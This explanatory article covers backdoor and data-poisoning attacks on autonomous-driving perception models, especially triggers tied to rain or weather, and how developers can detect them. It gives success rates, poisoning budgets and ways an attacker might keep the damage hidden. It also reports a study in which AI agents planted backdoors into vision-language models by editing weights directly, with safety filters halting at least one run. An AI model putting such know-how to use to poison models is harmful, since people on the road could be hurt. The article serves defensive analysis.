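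Because the backdoor also needs a coloured square, the attacker still has to visit the target sign. Suppose they stick a square on a stop sign that 1,000 cars pass each day, and the cars use the storm subnetwork 3% of the time. On average, about 30 cars a day would pass the sign while running the backdoored subnetwork, compared with all 1,000 if the backdoor worked in every subnetwork. The gate makes the attack harder to discover, but it also leaves most passing cars unaffected.

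An attacker could try to do without the square by making the storm subnetwork misread every stop sign. Rain alone would then trigger the attack, as the press release implies, if the car selected that subnetwork whenever it rained. But an ordinary accuracy test of the storm subnetwork would reveal the fault, because the fault would no longer depend on a hidden trigger. The published experiments don't include this version of the attack.

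### Do cars use SuperNets?

The claim that any autonomous vehicle could be affected is also too broad because VillainNet requires a SuperNet. Oygenblik and colleagues describe SuperNets as an emerging technology. They did not test production systems or give an example of a production car that switches subnetworks as it drives.

SuperNets were originally a way to avoid training a separate network for every type of device. Cai and colleagues tested theirs on phones, graphics cards and other processors. For each device, they searched before deployment for the subnetwork with the best accuracy at the required speed. A car maker who used a SuperNet this way would install one subnetwork and run it in all weather. The coloured square would work only if that subnetwork contained the backdoor, and it would then work on sunny days too.

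Weather can also decide which components run in a system without a SuperNet. A car might load a separate model at night or clean up its camera images when it rains. An attacker could poison such a component by ordinary means, without having to confine the backdoor, but the car maker would have only a few components to test.

### A rain-removal network that changes signs

The rain-removal network that Ding and colleagues poisoned in 2019 is a component of this kind. It learns from pairs of images that show the same scene with and without raindrops. The attacker pastes a red traffic light into the rainy image and a green one into the same place in the clean image, so the network learns to turn red lights green as it removes rain. Training uses no labels, and the network is already meant to alter images.

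Besides the two attacks on traffic lights, one with a cartoon pattern as the trigger and one without, Ding and colleagues tried an attack that changed speed-limit signs from 30 to 80 km/h. Each attack altered 6.25% of the training pairs. In the attack that used the pattern, half of these pairs didn't contain it, and the light in them was left unchanged so that the network would learn to change the light only when the pattern was present.

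The tests used separate images of signs and lights from vehicle cameras. By a standard measure of image similarity, the altered light resembled the attacker's green light almost three times as closely as the original red light did. With the cartoon pattern as a trigger, the ratio was about 2.6. For speed-limit signs, similarity rose by only about a tenth, presumably because a 30 sign already looks much like an 80 sign. These figures compare images and don't measure how often a sign-reading model would output 80 instead of 30. The backdoored networks still removed raindrops almost as well as clean networks, with quality scores less than 2% lower.

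Two defences designed for classifiers did not work well. One removes neurons that a backdoor may be using and then retrains the network. The retrained network turned red lights black instead of green, which is also dangerous, and was worse at removing raindrops. The other defence sorts training data into two groups, one of which is meant to contain all the poisoned images, but on average each group contained half of them. Ding and colleagues suggest training on small, randomly cropped pieces of each image. An attacker would then have to alter more images and place any trigger close to the light, where an inspector would be more likely to notice it. In preliminary tests, however, Ding and colleagues could still poison some models trained this way.

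As with VillainNet, the researchers did not test weather as a gate. If a car ran the rain-removal network only in the rain, road tests in dry weather would never run it. If the car ran it on every image, the version without a trigger might also change lights on dry days, and the car's developers would probably notice quickly.

The network's position in the pipeline makes the fault more serious, because every model that uses the cleaned image receives the same false sign. A second sign reader would not help unless it received the original image. Comparing readings from the original and cleaned images would be a simple check. In light rain the readings should usually agree, so a sign that reads 30 before cleaning and 80 afterwards would point to a fault in the rain-removal network.

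## Why driving and perception systems are exposed, and what limits the attacker

Attackers may be able to tamper with a driving model's training data, labels or finished weights, because few developers collect all their own data, label it and train every network themselves. The data also already contain the weather that would serve as the trigger. But an attacker who relies on weather cannot control when the backdoor activates, and a common trigger may reveal the fault before it harms anyone.

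### Who handles the data and the models

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents 100,000 driving videos that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded. A single driver could not poison much of the collection, since even 5% would be 5,000 videos, but a company that stores or labels the footage could. Other collections involve fewer people. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) filmed Boston and Singapore from two cars, picked 1,000 scenes by hand, and had expert annotators label them with several rounds of checking. These checks should catch many false labels, unless the attacker is one of the checkers.

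Newer models are trained on more footage than anyone is likely to inspect. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that generate driving video, trained on footage from 28 countries provided by an outside supplier, NATIX. One person would need about 690 eight-hour days to watch all of it. Faces and number plates in the footage are blurred, so an inspector cannot treat every altered patch of pixels as suspicious. The models also depend on an image encoder from another project, and the team has released its pretrained models for others to build on. A backdoor planted early in such a chain could reach developers who never dealt with the attacker.

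Someone who can replace a shared model no longer needs poisoned data or much skill. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents can plant backdoors by editing a model's weights directly, with no training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each run cost less than $30, and safety filters halted at least one. The successful runs planted backdoors in five openly available vision-language models. Attack success rates were 93–100% for the three models that screen images for harmful content and 78–100% for the two that read text in images, with almost no change in performance on clean images.

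The triggers were faint pixel patterns that software adds to an image, so these results don't show that an agent could tie a backdoor to rain. The study also didn't test any driving models. In the same study, another agent, which could read the weights but not run the model, flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. But it looked for traces of local edits, which a backdoor learned from thousands of mislabelled images may not leave.

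### Rain, snow and night in driving datasets

An attacker who wants to use rain as a trigger without altering any images needs enough rainy images to mislabel. The supply varies widely between public datasets:

| Dataset | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 19.4% | None | Not given | 11.6% |
| BDD100K | 7.3% | At least 7.3% | 0.1% | About as much as day |
| Waymo Open | 0.6% | Not given | Not given | 9.9% |
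| W3DA | 12.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 12.8% |

The nuScenes rain and night figures come from Caesar and colleagues. *DriveDiTFit* (2024), which supplies the Waymo figures, puts rain in nuScenes at 21.9%, so the count depends partly on the definition of rain. The BDD100K weather shares are for the 10,000 validation images, of which *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) counts 725 as rainy and 13 as foggy. W3DA, described in *Where, What, Why* (2025), is a dataset for studying where drivers look. *PAVE* (2025), a newer dataset from production vehicles, also has little bad weather or automated driving at night so far.

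Fog is probably too rare in these datasets to serve as a trigger. If fog is as common in BDD100K's training set as in its validation set, about 90 of the 70,000 training images are foggy. Rain is too common in nuScenes, where about 7,800 of the 40,000 annotated frames are rainy. An attacker who relabelled them all would poison 19% of the dataset, and one who relabelled only some would leave correctly labelled rainy frames that train the model against the backdoor.

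Rain at night would be a more manageable trigger. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in about 2.3% of nuScenes, or 900 frames. But each 20-second scene has 40 frames, so those 900 come from only 22 or 23 scenes, and a model could learn to recognise the streets in them instead of the weather.

### Backdoors that need only false labels

In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Rong, Shen and colleagues use clouds to illustrate an attack that changes only the training labels. If a dishonest annotator gives every photograph taken on a cloudy day the same false label, the model may learn to give that label whenever the day is cloudy. They recommend a trigger feature that occurs in about as many images as the attacker can relabel. Correctly labelled examples weaken the backdoor if the feature is more common, and the model may memorise individual images instead of learning what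 they share if it is much rarer.

They did not test clouds. Their trigger was a certain combination of brightnesses in one corner of the image, an area of only nine pixels in the colour photographs. They relabelled the 5% of training images that matched it best, and then measured the ASR in two ways:

| Data and model | ASR on unaltered images with the feature | ASR on images altered to have it |
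|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

With ten classes, chance would give about 10%. The first column of results is the relevant one for weather, since nobody would alter the image in a weather attack. It shows that false labels can create a backdoor that responds to unaltered images, although a few pixels in a fixed position are much easier for a model to learn than a cloudy sky.

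Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, let a neural network choose the feature. Their method, GCB, looks for a feature that already occurs in the training images, is easy for a model to detect, and is unrelated to the correct labels. In their illustration, the feature is the background colour. The attacker relabels the images that show the feature most clearly. Averaged over six datasets, including German traffic signs, GCB reached an ASR of 92.1% with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Earlier label-only methods needed a poisoning rate of 10% to reach an ASR of 50.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

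GCB also worked when the attacker saw only part of the data, as one annotator among many would. With access to a tenth of the training images, its ASR was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. A standard tool for finding wrong labels did not help, because it looks for labels in which the model has low confidence, and the model had high confidence in these false labels.

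Xu and colleagues also tested segmentation on everyday photographs. They measured how far the model's output on triggered images was from the attacker's target. This error fell from 1.21 for a clean model to 0.30 with 1% poisoning, while the error on clean images hardly changed. They give no attack success rate (ASR) for this test, so it is unclear how often a whole object would disappear.

The 92.1% figure does not apply to weather. In GCB's tests, a generator added the chosen feature to each image, much as the sunset generator did in the attack by Cheng and colleagues. Rain meets the first requirement, since it already occurs in road images. It may not meet the second, because a network that Yu and colleagues trained to recognise weather and scene type in BDD100K had an average accuracy of only around 50% to 60%. It only partly meets the third, because it changes which objects appear and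 how clearly the camera captures them.

One of GCB's control experiments used darkness as the trigger, which is closer to a natural condition. Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of images, and the ASR was 42.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 100% and 96.7% for the feature the method chose. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the ASR for darkness was 11.4% and 8.1%. They conclude that triggers chosen by hand are ineffective, but this experiment also used a simpler generator to darken the test images, which may explain part of the gap.

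Wenger and colleagues searched the ordinary photographs in ImageNet and Open Images for physical objects that could serve as triggers. They required at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images per class, and found many usable triggers in each dataset, including chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. Models trained on their Open Images selections gave the attacker's label to 68% of photographs containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When they skipped the step that separates classes that often appear together, the figures fell to 63% and 58%. The poisoning rate was 20%, about the share of rain in nuScenes. A label-only rain backdoor therefore seems possible, but it would probably need far more false labels than GCB and work less reliably.

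### Poor performance as cover

Engineers expect perception to get worse in the dark and in the rain, so a fault planted by an attacker may not surprise them. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K. It scored 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times, a loss of almost a quarter with no attacker involved. Training on a random mixture of images narrowed the gap, with scores of 29.5 and 26.0. If a backdoor made the model miss only some pedestrians, engineers could mistake its effect for this ordinary drop in performance.

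However, this cover is not very secure. A team that mistakes the backdoor for an ordinary weakness in rain will probably collect more rainy images, label them correctly and retrain the model. That may weaken the backdoor even if nobody suspects sabotage.

### The attacker cannot order rain

A weather trigger is a poor way to harm a particular person at a particular place, because an attacker can't make it rain on a chosen street at a chosen minute. An attacker can, however, put mud on a road, as in BadLANE's robot test, or switch on an ultraviolet lamp as a car approaches.

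An attacker can use forecasts to choose a day when rain is likely in a city, but not to choose the junction where it will fall. Waiting also improves the odds. If a commuter makes 40 trips a month and each has an independent 10% chance of rain, the chance of at least one rainy trip that month is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. Even in rain, though, a backdoor that hides pedestrians does no harm until one steps in front of the car, and by then the car may be carrying someone other than the commuter.

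An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can leave the trigger to the weather. One storm can expose every car in a city to the trigger at the same time, whereas a sticker trigger would need a great many stickers to reach as many cars. The attacker can also be far away when the storm comes, and may have last had contact with the data months earlier.

A driverless taxi operator could suspend service in heavy rain to prevent attacks triggered by it. Other triggers would remain, such as roads that are still wet after the rain stops and low sun on dry days. Private owners might also keep driving in heavy rain.

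These arguments are about what an attacker could do. In all the experiments described here, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results don't show how often anyone attempts this against cars in use.

### A common trigger exposes itself

Xu and colleagues explain why label-only attacks usually cost accuracy. If a feature occurs in a share $p$ of the training images, it will occur in about the same share of ordinary test images, and the backdoor will activate there too. If the attack works on a share $a$ of those images, clean accuracy as the developer measures it falls by roughly

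$$p \times a.$$

If all the rain in nuScenes triggered the backdoor and the ASR were 90%, the loss would be 0.194 × 0.9, or about 17 percentage points. Few developers would overlook that. GCB avoids such a loss by using a feature that is rare in ordinary images and adding it with software when needed, which an attacker who waits for rain cannot do. Wenger and colleagues excluded people and body parts from their list of triggers because these appear by accident in so many photographs.

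The attacker can reduce the loss by corrupting only one kind of object. The average nuScenes frame contains seven pedestrians. If rainy frames contain as many, deleting every pedestrian box from them would remove about 54,000 of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes, just under 4%. The damage would appear mainly in the score for pedestrians in rain, which a developer might not calculate separately.

A backdoor triggered by rain would also be harder to detect if the test set contained little rain. With the Waymo dataset's proportions, 10,000 test images would include about 60 rainy ones, so overall accuracy would fall by at most about 0.6 percentage points even if the model failed on all of them. A company's private test data may contain much more rain than its public dataset.

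The fault would be easier to notice once many cars were on the road. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day in a city where it rains 10% of the time, would average 1,000 hours of rainy driving a day. One visible error per 100 hours of that driving would produce ten reports a day. If the trigger also required a second condition, such as darkness, there would be fewer reports but also less harm.

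### How far a second sensor helps

Caesar and colleagues note that cameras, LiDAR and radar fail in different ways in difficult conditions, and cite earlier work suggesting that combining them offers some protection against sabotage. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this protection in detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, with the trigger only in the camera images.

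Many of these detectors project the LiDAR points onto the camera image and attach image information to each point. LiDAR points are sparse, so most pixels of a small sticker have no matching point and are not used. The remaining pixels also change from scene to scene, which makes a detailed pattern hard for the model to learn.

BadFusion gets around this with a patch of almost uniform colour, 15 pixels square, placed where a vehicle has the most LiDAR points. Any pixels that survive then look much the same. The attacker does not need LiDAR data during the attack, because a separate network predicts the best position from the camera image. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training data from KITTI, a German dataset recorded mostly in clear daytime weather, and tried to make the boxes around cars shrink:

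| Detector | ASR of three older camera attacks | ASR of BadFusion |
|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39%, 47%, 49% | 95% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5%, 7%, 8% | 91% |
| EPNet | 6%, 92%, 95% | 92% |

On MVX-Net, the older attacks also reduced the score on clean data from 94 to between 19 and 65, so a developer would have rejected those models. On EPNet, which uses image features more continuously, two of the older attacks worked about as well as BadFusion. Combining sensors therefore gave MVX-Net strong protection but EPNet very little. BadFusion's attack success rate on MVX-Net fell to 80% with a more realistic sticker design and to 62% with a larger patch at the same poisoning rate.

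Focals Conv-F would probably offer less protection against rain than it did against a small trigger. The protection works because the detector discards most of a small trigger, but rain covers the whole image, so nearly every pixel the detector keeps comes from a rainy scene. Nobody has tested this, and KITTI would be a poor dataset for it.

False labels could also undermine the second sensor. In nuScenes, one box describes an object for the camera, the LiDAR and the radar. If an annotator deletes a pedestrian's box from a rainy scene, every model trained on that scene learns from the same omission. A separate LiDAR detector might not learn the backdoor, however, because rain looks different or less distinct in LiDAR data. The safest arrangement would be a second detector trained on labels from a different supplier, with a planner that responds cautiously whenever the two detectors disagree.

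### World models and end-to-end driving

Some newer systems plan without a list of labelled objects. In one design, a world model predicts how the scene in front of the car will develop, and an action module uses the internal representation of that prediction to choose a path. The world model learns from ordinary video by predicting later frames from earlier ones. A dishonest annotator therefore has no labels to falsify at this stage, but a dishonest supplier of footage could still poison the training data.

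*BadDreamer* exploits it. The researchers took clips of eight frames, inserted the yellow delivery rider into the first four, and left the last four as the camera recorded them. The rider seems to vanish halfway through, and the model learns to predict an empty road whenever such a rider approaches. They did not touch the data that teach the action module how to drive. The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four frames that the model received:

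| Poisoned share of clips | Rider missing from the prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

An unsafe path is one that continues ahead when the car should slow down or give way. With 5% poisoning, a rider in blue led to both failures in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so the model had learned a fairly specific trigger. On clean data, the backdoored system predicted both video and paths slightly better than the one without a backdoor, so a buyer comparing them on those scores would have chosen the backdoored one.

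The trigger is still a rider, made to fit each scene's weather, and the attacker has to send one or wait for one to appear. To make rain the trigger, an attacker would have to reverse the method, leaving the first frames alone because the rain is already in the clip and erasing a real pedestrian from the later ones. Editing the footage this way is more work than changing a label and may leave traces.

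A rain shower usually lasts for minutes, so it would be present in all four frames of a clip, which gives it an advantage over the rider as a trigger. With 5% poisoning, the combined failure rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when the tests included clips in which the rider appeared in only some of the frames.

*BadDreamer* tested one driving system, which had only a front camera, and did not let the system drive. It is therefore unknown whether the car would correct its path as the rider came closer. Each new set of frames would still show the rider, so the same false prediction might repeat.

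World models may also let developers rely less on footage they cannot check. Besnier and colleagues cut the footage for one of their smaller models from 5,500 hours to 55, without shortening the training, and its prediction error rose by only about 4%. One person could watch 55 hours in seven working days. Larger models will probably need more varied footage, and a small collection may contain very little bad weather. If rain made up 0.6% of it, as in the Waymo dataset, the 55 hours would include about 20 minutes of rain.

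## Finding a weather-triggered backdoor before deployment

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the model's errors under chosen conditions. Researchers designed most data checks and model scanners for pattern triggers, and these tools work poorly when the trigger is common, varies from image to image and fills the frame. Testing the model under chosen conditions suits weather triggers better, because a tester can guess that rain might be a trigger but is unlikely to guess a particular yellow square.

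| Check | What goes in | What raises the alarm | Difficulty with weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Training images, their labels and a model trained on them | A distinct subgroup within one class | Honest rainy images also form a subgroup |
| Model scan | The finished model, sometimes with clean images | An unusually small trigger or an unusually dominant class | Wet scenes are not small triggers, and honest models have hidden triggers too |
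| Test by condition | The model, a trusted reference model and scenes in different weather | A much larger loss than the reference model's | Someone has to think of the condition |

### Odd subgroups in the training data

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 images of speed-limit signs, 200 of them rainy, and a dishonest annotator adds 100 rainy images of stop signs labelled as speed limits. Activation clustering runs all 2,100 images with that label through the trained model and records the activity of the last hidden layer. It then reduces each record to a few numbers and sorts the images into two clusters. The method assumes that the model recognises the sign in a correctly labelled image but the trigger in a poisoned one, so the two kinds should separate. It flags a small, clearly separate cluster as suspicious.

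This is plausible for a yellow square, because correctly labeled images almost never contain one. But rainy images differ from dry ones even when their labels are correct. The method might produce a dry cluster of 1,800 images and a rainy cluster of 300, with only 100 of the rainy images poisoned. Without the poisoned images, the class could still split into 1,800 and 200, so the split would be weak evidence of poisoning. Deleting the rainy cluster would remove the poisoned images, but also every correctly labeled image of a speed-limit sign in the rain.

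Another method, called spectral signatures, gives each image a score. If $r_i$ is the model's internal record of image $i$, $\bar r$ is the average for the class, and $v$ is the direction in which the records vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer removes the images with the highest scores, typically one and a half times as many as they think the attacker poisoned.

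Weather can determine $v$ even when the trigger is a sticker. A subgroup with a share $q$ of the class, at a distance $d$ from the rest, adds $q(1-q)d^2$ to the variance in its direction. Rainy images that make up 10% of the class at a distance of 6 add 3.24, while images with a yellow square that make up 2% at a distance of 10 add only 1.96. The method could then remove clean rainy images and leave the ones with yellow squares. If rain is the trigger, clean and poisoned rainy images may score about equally, so removing 150 of the 300 rainy images would remove only about 50 of the 100 poisoned ones.

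The experimental evidence for this weakness is indirect. Jiang reports that the uniform colour shift, which resembles a change of lighting, bypasses spectral signatures. Tao, Wang and colleagues found in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* that activation clustering could not detect images whose triggers exploit features that a normally trained model has already learned. Rain is probably such a feature in a driving model.

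Neither method suits an attack that deletes labels. If an annotator removes the boxes around pedestrians in rainy scenes, those pedestrians no longer belong to any class, so there is no odd subgroup to find.

A simpler check is to have a second annotator label a sample of the rainy images. In the example, ten random images from the 300 rainy ones would have a 98% chance of including at least one mislabelled stop sign. A sample from the whole class would need about 83 images for the same chance. This check wouldn't expose a clean-label attack such as Refool, in which every label is correct.

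### Searching the model for a small trigger

Someone who receives only a finished model has no training data to inspect. Neural Cleanse instead tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and some clean images. For each class $t$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\operatorname{average}_x\ \ell\big(M((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when pasting the pattern onto any image makes the model output $t$. The second term penalizes large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Every class has a solution, since a mask that covers the whole picture can replace it with an example of $t$. A backdoor should make the mask for one class unusually small.

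Neural Cleanse uses an outlier test to identify unusually small masks. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 25, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median size is 82.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation gives 18.5. The smallest mask is 57.5 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 57.5/18.5, or 3.1. Neural Cleanse flags a model if a class with a small mask has an index above 2. If the smallest mask covered 55 pixels instead of 25, its index would be 1.5 and the model would pass.

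This test is poorly suited to weather triggers. The rain overlay from the crowd-counting attack fits the formula exactly, with a mask of 0.3 at every pixel and the rain picture as the pattern. But on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this mask has a size of about 15,000, compared with 400 for an opaque square 20 pixels wide. A classifier with such a trigger would probably pass unless it also responded to a small part of the overlay. Real rain doesn't fit the formula at all because it changes each image differently.

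ABS, another scanner, raises the activity of one neuron at a time while the model processes clean images. If this makes the model assign the images to one class, ABS uses that neuron to guide a search for a trigger. It can also search for a simple image filter, so it has a better chance of finding triggers that change colour or light.

### Scanner results for the sunset trigger

Cheng and colleagues tested both scanners on the nine classifiers with their sunset backdoor. The table gives the Neural Cleanse anomaly index and the number of neurons from which ABS could reconstruct a trigger before detoxification, the retraining that removes simple cues such as a purple tint:

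| Dataset | Model | Neural Cleanse index | ABS neurons before detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 1.63 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 1.85 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 1.79 | 2 |
| German traffic signs | NiN | 1.85 | 3 |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 1.53 | 5 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet32 | 1.92 | None |
| Faces | VGG | 1.44 | None |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 1.80 | None |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | ResNet101 | 1.31 | None |

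Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.75 would have caught five of them, but Cheng and colleagues don't report anomaly indices for clean versions of the same models, so it is unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause. They attribute the failure to the trigger's size, since the sunset light changes the whole image.

Before detoxification, ABS flagged the five models in which it found such neurons, but it flagged none afterward. An attacker who only supplies data cannot detoxify the model, so ABS may be more useful against poisoned data than its failure on detoxified models suggests. However, it missed four models even before detoxification, including all three trained on larger images.

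Other scanners learn from examples. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) trains a set of test images so that clean and backdoored models respond to them differently. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models. It reached 95% accuracy on those models but missed all three sunset models they tried, which contained a kind of trigger that was not among its examples.

Such scanners can also fail on an unfamiliar network design. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested ULP and a similar scanner on traffic-sign models with patch triggers. On the simple design used in training, both separated clean from backdoored models well, scoring 0.92 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On MobileNetV2, which was not used in training, they scored 0.47 to 0.54. ARCGEN further processes the models' outputs to make them less dependent on the design, which improved detection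 on unseen designs by up to 42.5%. It still needs example backdoors, and the attacks listed in the paper, such as patches, stripes and warped images, do not include weather.

Segmentation models require more searches. Neural Cleanse searches once per class, but a segmentation backdoor turns one victim class into one target class, so with 20 categories there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs to search. The small-mask test would still be unsuited to weather triggers. The stealth that Wang and colleagues attribute to their Weather Backdoor Attack refers to how the trigger looks to a person, not whether a scanner can find it.

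### Detectors for semantic backdoors

Some detectors make no assumption about the size of the trigger. SODA, presented at USENIX Security 2024, uses causal analysis to measure how hidden neurons contribute to the model's predictions. It gives each class a score and treats a class with an outlying score as the likely target of a backdoor.

Berta and colleagues propose a different approach, based on mystery shopping. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model on the authority's data using a specified procedure. The authority then has to decide whether the company added a backdoor.

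The authority trains 14 honest and 14 backdoored models of its own with the same procedure. It runs the company's model and its own honest models on the same images and measures how much their outputs differ. It then calculates the spread of these differences across the images, because a backdoored model's outputs may match those of honest models on most images and differ sharply on a few. If the spread exceeds a threshold, the authority classes the company's model as backdoored. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own honest and backdoored models.

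The method works best if the authority requests adversarial training, in which the model learns from images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Berta and colleagues compared detectors on pools of 28 CIFAR-10 models, half of them backdoored. Guessing would classify about 14 correctly:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Mild adversarial training | Stronger adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
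| Mystery shopping, with ordinary test images | 26 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Mystery shopping, with generated images | 26 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| K-Arm, which searches for small triggers | 19 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| SODA | 15 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 23 of 28 |

Ex-Ray, a scanner presented as handling combined triggers, classified 14 to 17 of 28 models correctly on another dataset. SODA did little better than chance when every class had a backdoor, because no class stood out from the others.

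The method generates images that the model confidently places in a class but that look unlike the class's training examples. When Berta and colleagues hid a backdoor for fruit and vegetables in the "horse" class, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. A similar search of a driving model might produce images of wet streets, which would help to identify the trigger. The generated images are more useful against a company that knows the method and trains its backdoored model to behave like one without a backdoor on clean images. In a test that included these disguised models, the generated images gave the right answer for about 86% of models, compared with 74% for ordinary test images.

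Berta and colleagues did not test weather triggers. A rain backdoor could be easier to detect than theirs because ordinary test images would include rainy scenes on which the suspect and clean models give different outputs.

More seriously, the authority needs clean training data. If a dishonest annotator has already mislabelled the rainy images, the authority's own models will learn the same backdoor, and the company's model will look normal by comparison. The method also cannot test a model trained on a company's private data, as many driving models are. It costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the threshold while the task remains secret. It may also flag a company that only cut training short to save money.

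### Probing the last stage of the network

Newer scanners look for the effects of a trigger inside the network. FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger as a change in the model's internal features instead of the image's pixels, which in principle suits a trigger that looks different in every image. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which does not reconstruct a trigger.

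HTell examines only the head, the last stage of the network, which turns internal features into class probabilities. It feeds random numbers into the head in place of features and averages the probability that each class receives. In a model without a backdoor, these averages should be fairly balanced. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that lead to the target class, so the head assigns too many of the random inputs to that class. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. It uses a slightly different measure for one network design.

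Yu and colleagues compared these scanners on 1,350 backdoored and 232 honest models:

| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% |

On a larger set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, whereas Neural Cleanse took more than a day for one large model.

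The 21 types of attack in these tests include patches, blended pictures, warped images and direct changes to the weights, but not weather. HTell might still detect a weather trigger, because its method does not depend on what the trigger looks like, and some of the tested triggers also differ from image to image. But Yu and colleagues first calibrated it on 85 clean and 485 backdoored classifiers. A backdoor that makes a detector miss pedestrians has "no object" as its target, and a clean detector already outputs that for most of an image. So the threshold would need new calibration, and an enlarged target might be harder to notice.

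Even a low rate of false alarms matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. At HTell's rates, a scan of all 1,000 would flag about 21 clean models and, almost certainly, the backdoored one. Fewer than one in 20 alarms would be correct, so a developer would still need another test before accusing a supplier.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some false alarms are caused by natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on a model no one has tampered with. "Natural" here refers to the trigger's origin, not to weather. In one untampered image classifier, Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the image that caused the model to put 94% of 50,000 test images into a single class. One example of a deliberately planted patch covered 4.6%, so a scanner that looks for small triggers would have good reason to flag the untampered model.

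Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models from the internet, including image, language and software-analysis models, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The backdoor scanners ABS and Neural Cleanse found 53 and 24 respectively, all triggered by patches.

Several natural backdoors resembled weather or light. Tao and colleagues searched 20 CIFAR-10 models with no planted backdoor for transformations similar to known attacks. Transformations resembling the sunset trigger had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.8%, and those resembling a reflection had one of 79.7%. They also searched for changes to an image's frequencies, meaning its coarse and fine detail. These changes had an average ASR of 89.4% across 20 models, and the pattern in the published example looked like raindrops or ripples on water.

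Models with no planted backdoor don't fail this way in ordinary rain or at sunset. Tao and colleagues computed the transformations specifically to cause errors. In Cheng and colleagues' test, clean CIFAR-10 models still classified more than half of the sunset images correctly. But finding a rain-like trigger with a scanner doesn't prove that anyone planted it, or that real rain would activate it.

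The training data seem to be the main cause of natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers on three models and tried them on others with different designs but the same training data, where most triggers worked on more than 70% of images. A tester could therefore reduce false alarms by trying the reconstructed trigger on a reference model trained on similar, trusted data. If it works equally well there, the backdoor is probably natural, but tampering becomes more likely if it works only on the suspect model.

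Whether a backdoor is natural or planted may not matter much to a buyer. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit either kind just as easily. The distinction matters more in a dispute with a supplier, or when deciding whether to discard the training data.

### The same scene, dry and wet

Testing a model separately under each natural condition, such as rain, avoids the need to reconstruct a trigger. The tester compares how much accuracy the suspect model and a trusted reference model each lose when the same scenes are wet instead of dry. The reference model must be trained on labels from a different source, or it may have learned the same backdoor.

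Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, each with one pedestrian, and 3% of the frames are rainy. Both models miss 5% of pedestrians in dry weather. In rain, the reference model misses 12% and the backdoored one 90%:

| | Frames | Missed by the reference model | Missed by the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,700 | 485 (5%) | 485 (5%) |
| Rainy | 300 | 36 (12%) | 270 (90%) |
| All | 10,000 | 521 (5.21%) | 755 (7.55%) |

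A developer who looked only at the overall miss rate would see 7.55% instead of 5.21% and might blame the training settings. The fault is clear when the rainy frames are examined separately. Rain raises the reference model's miss rate by 7 percentage points and the suspect's by 85, so the ordinary difficulty of rain doesn't explain 78 points of the suspect's increase.

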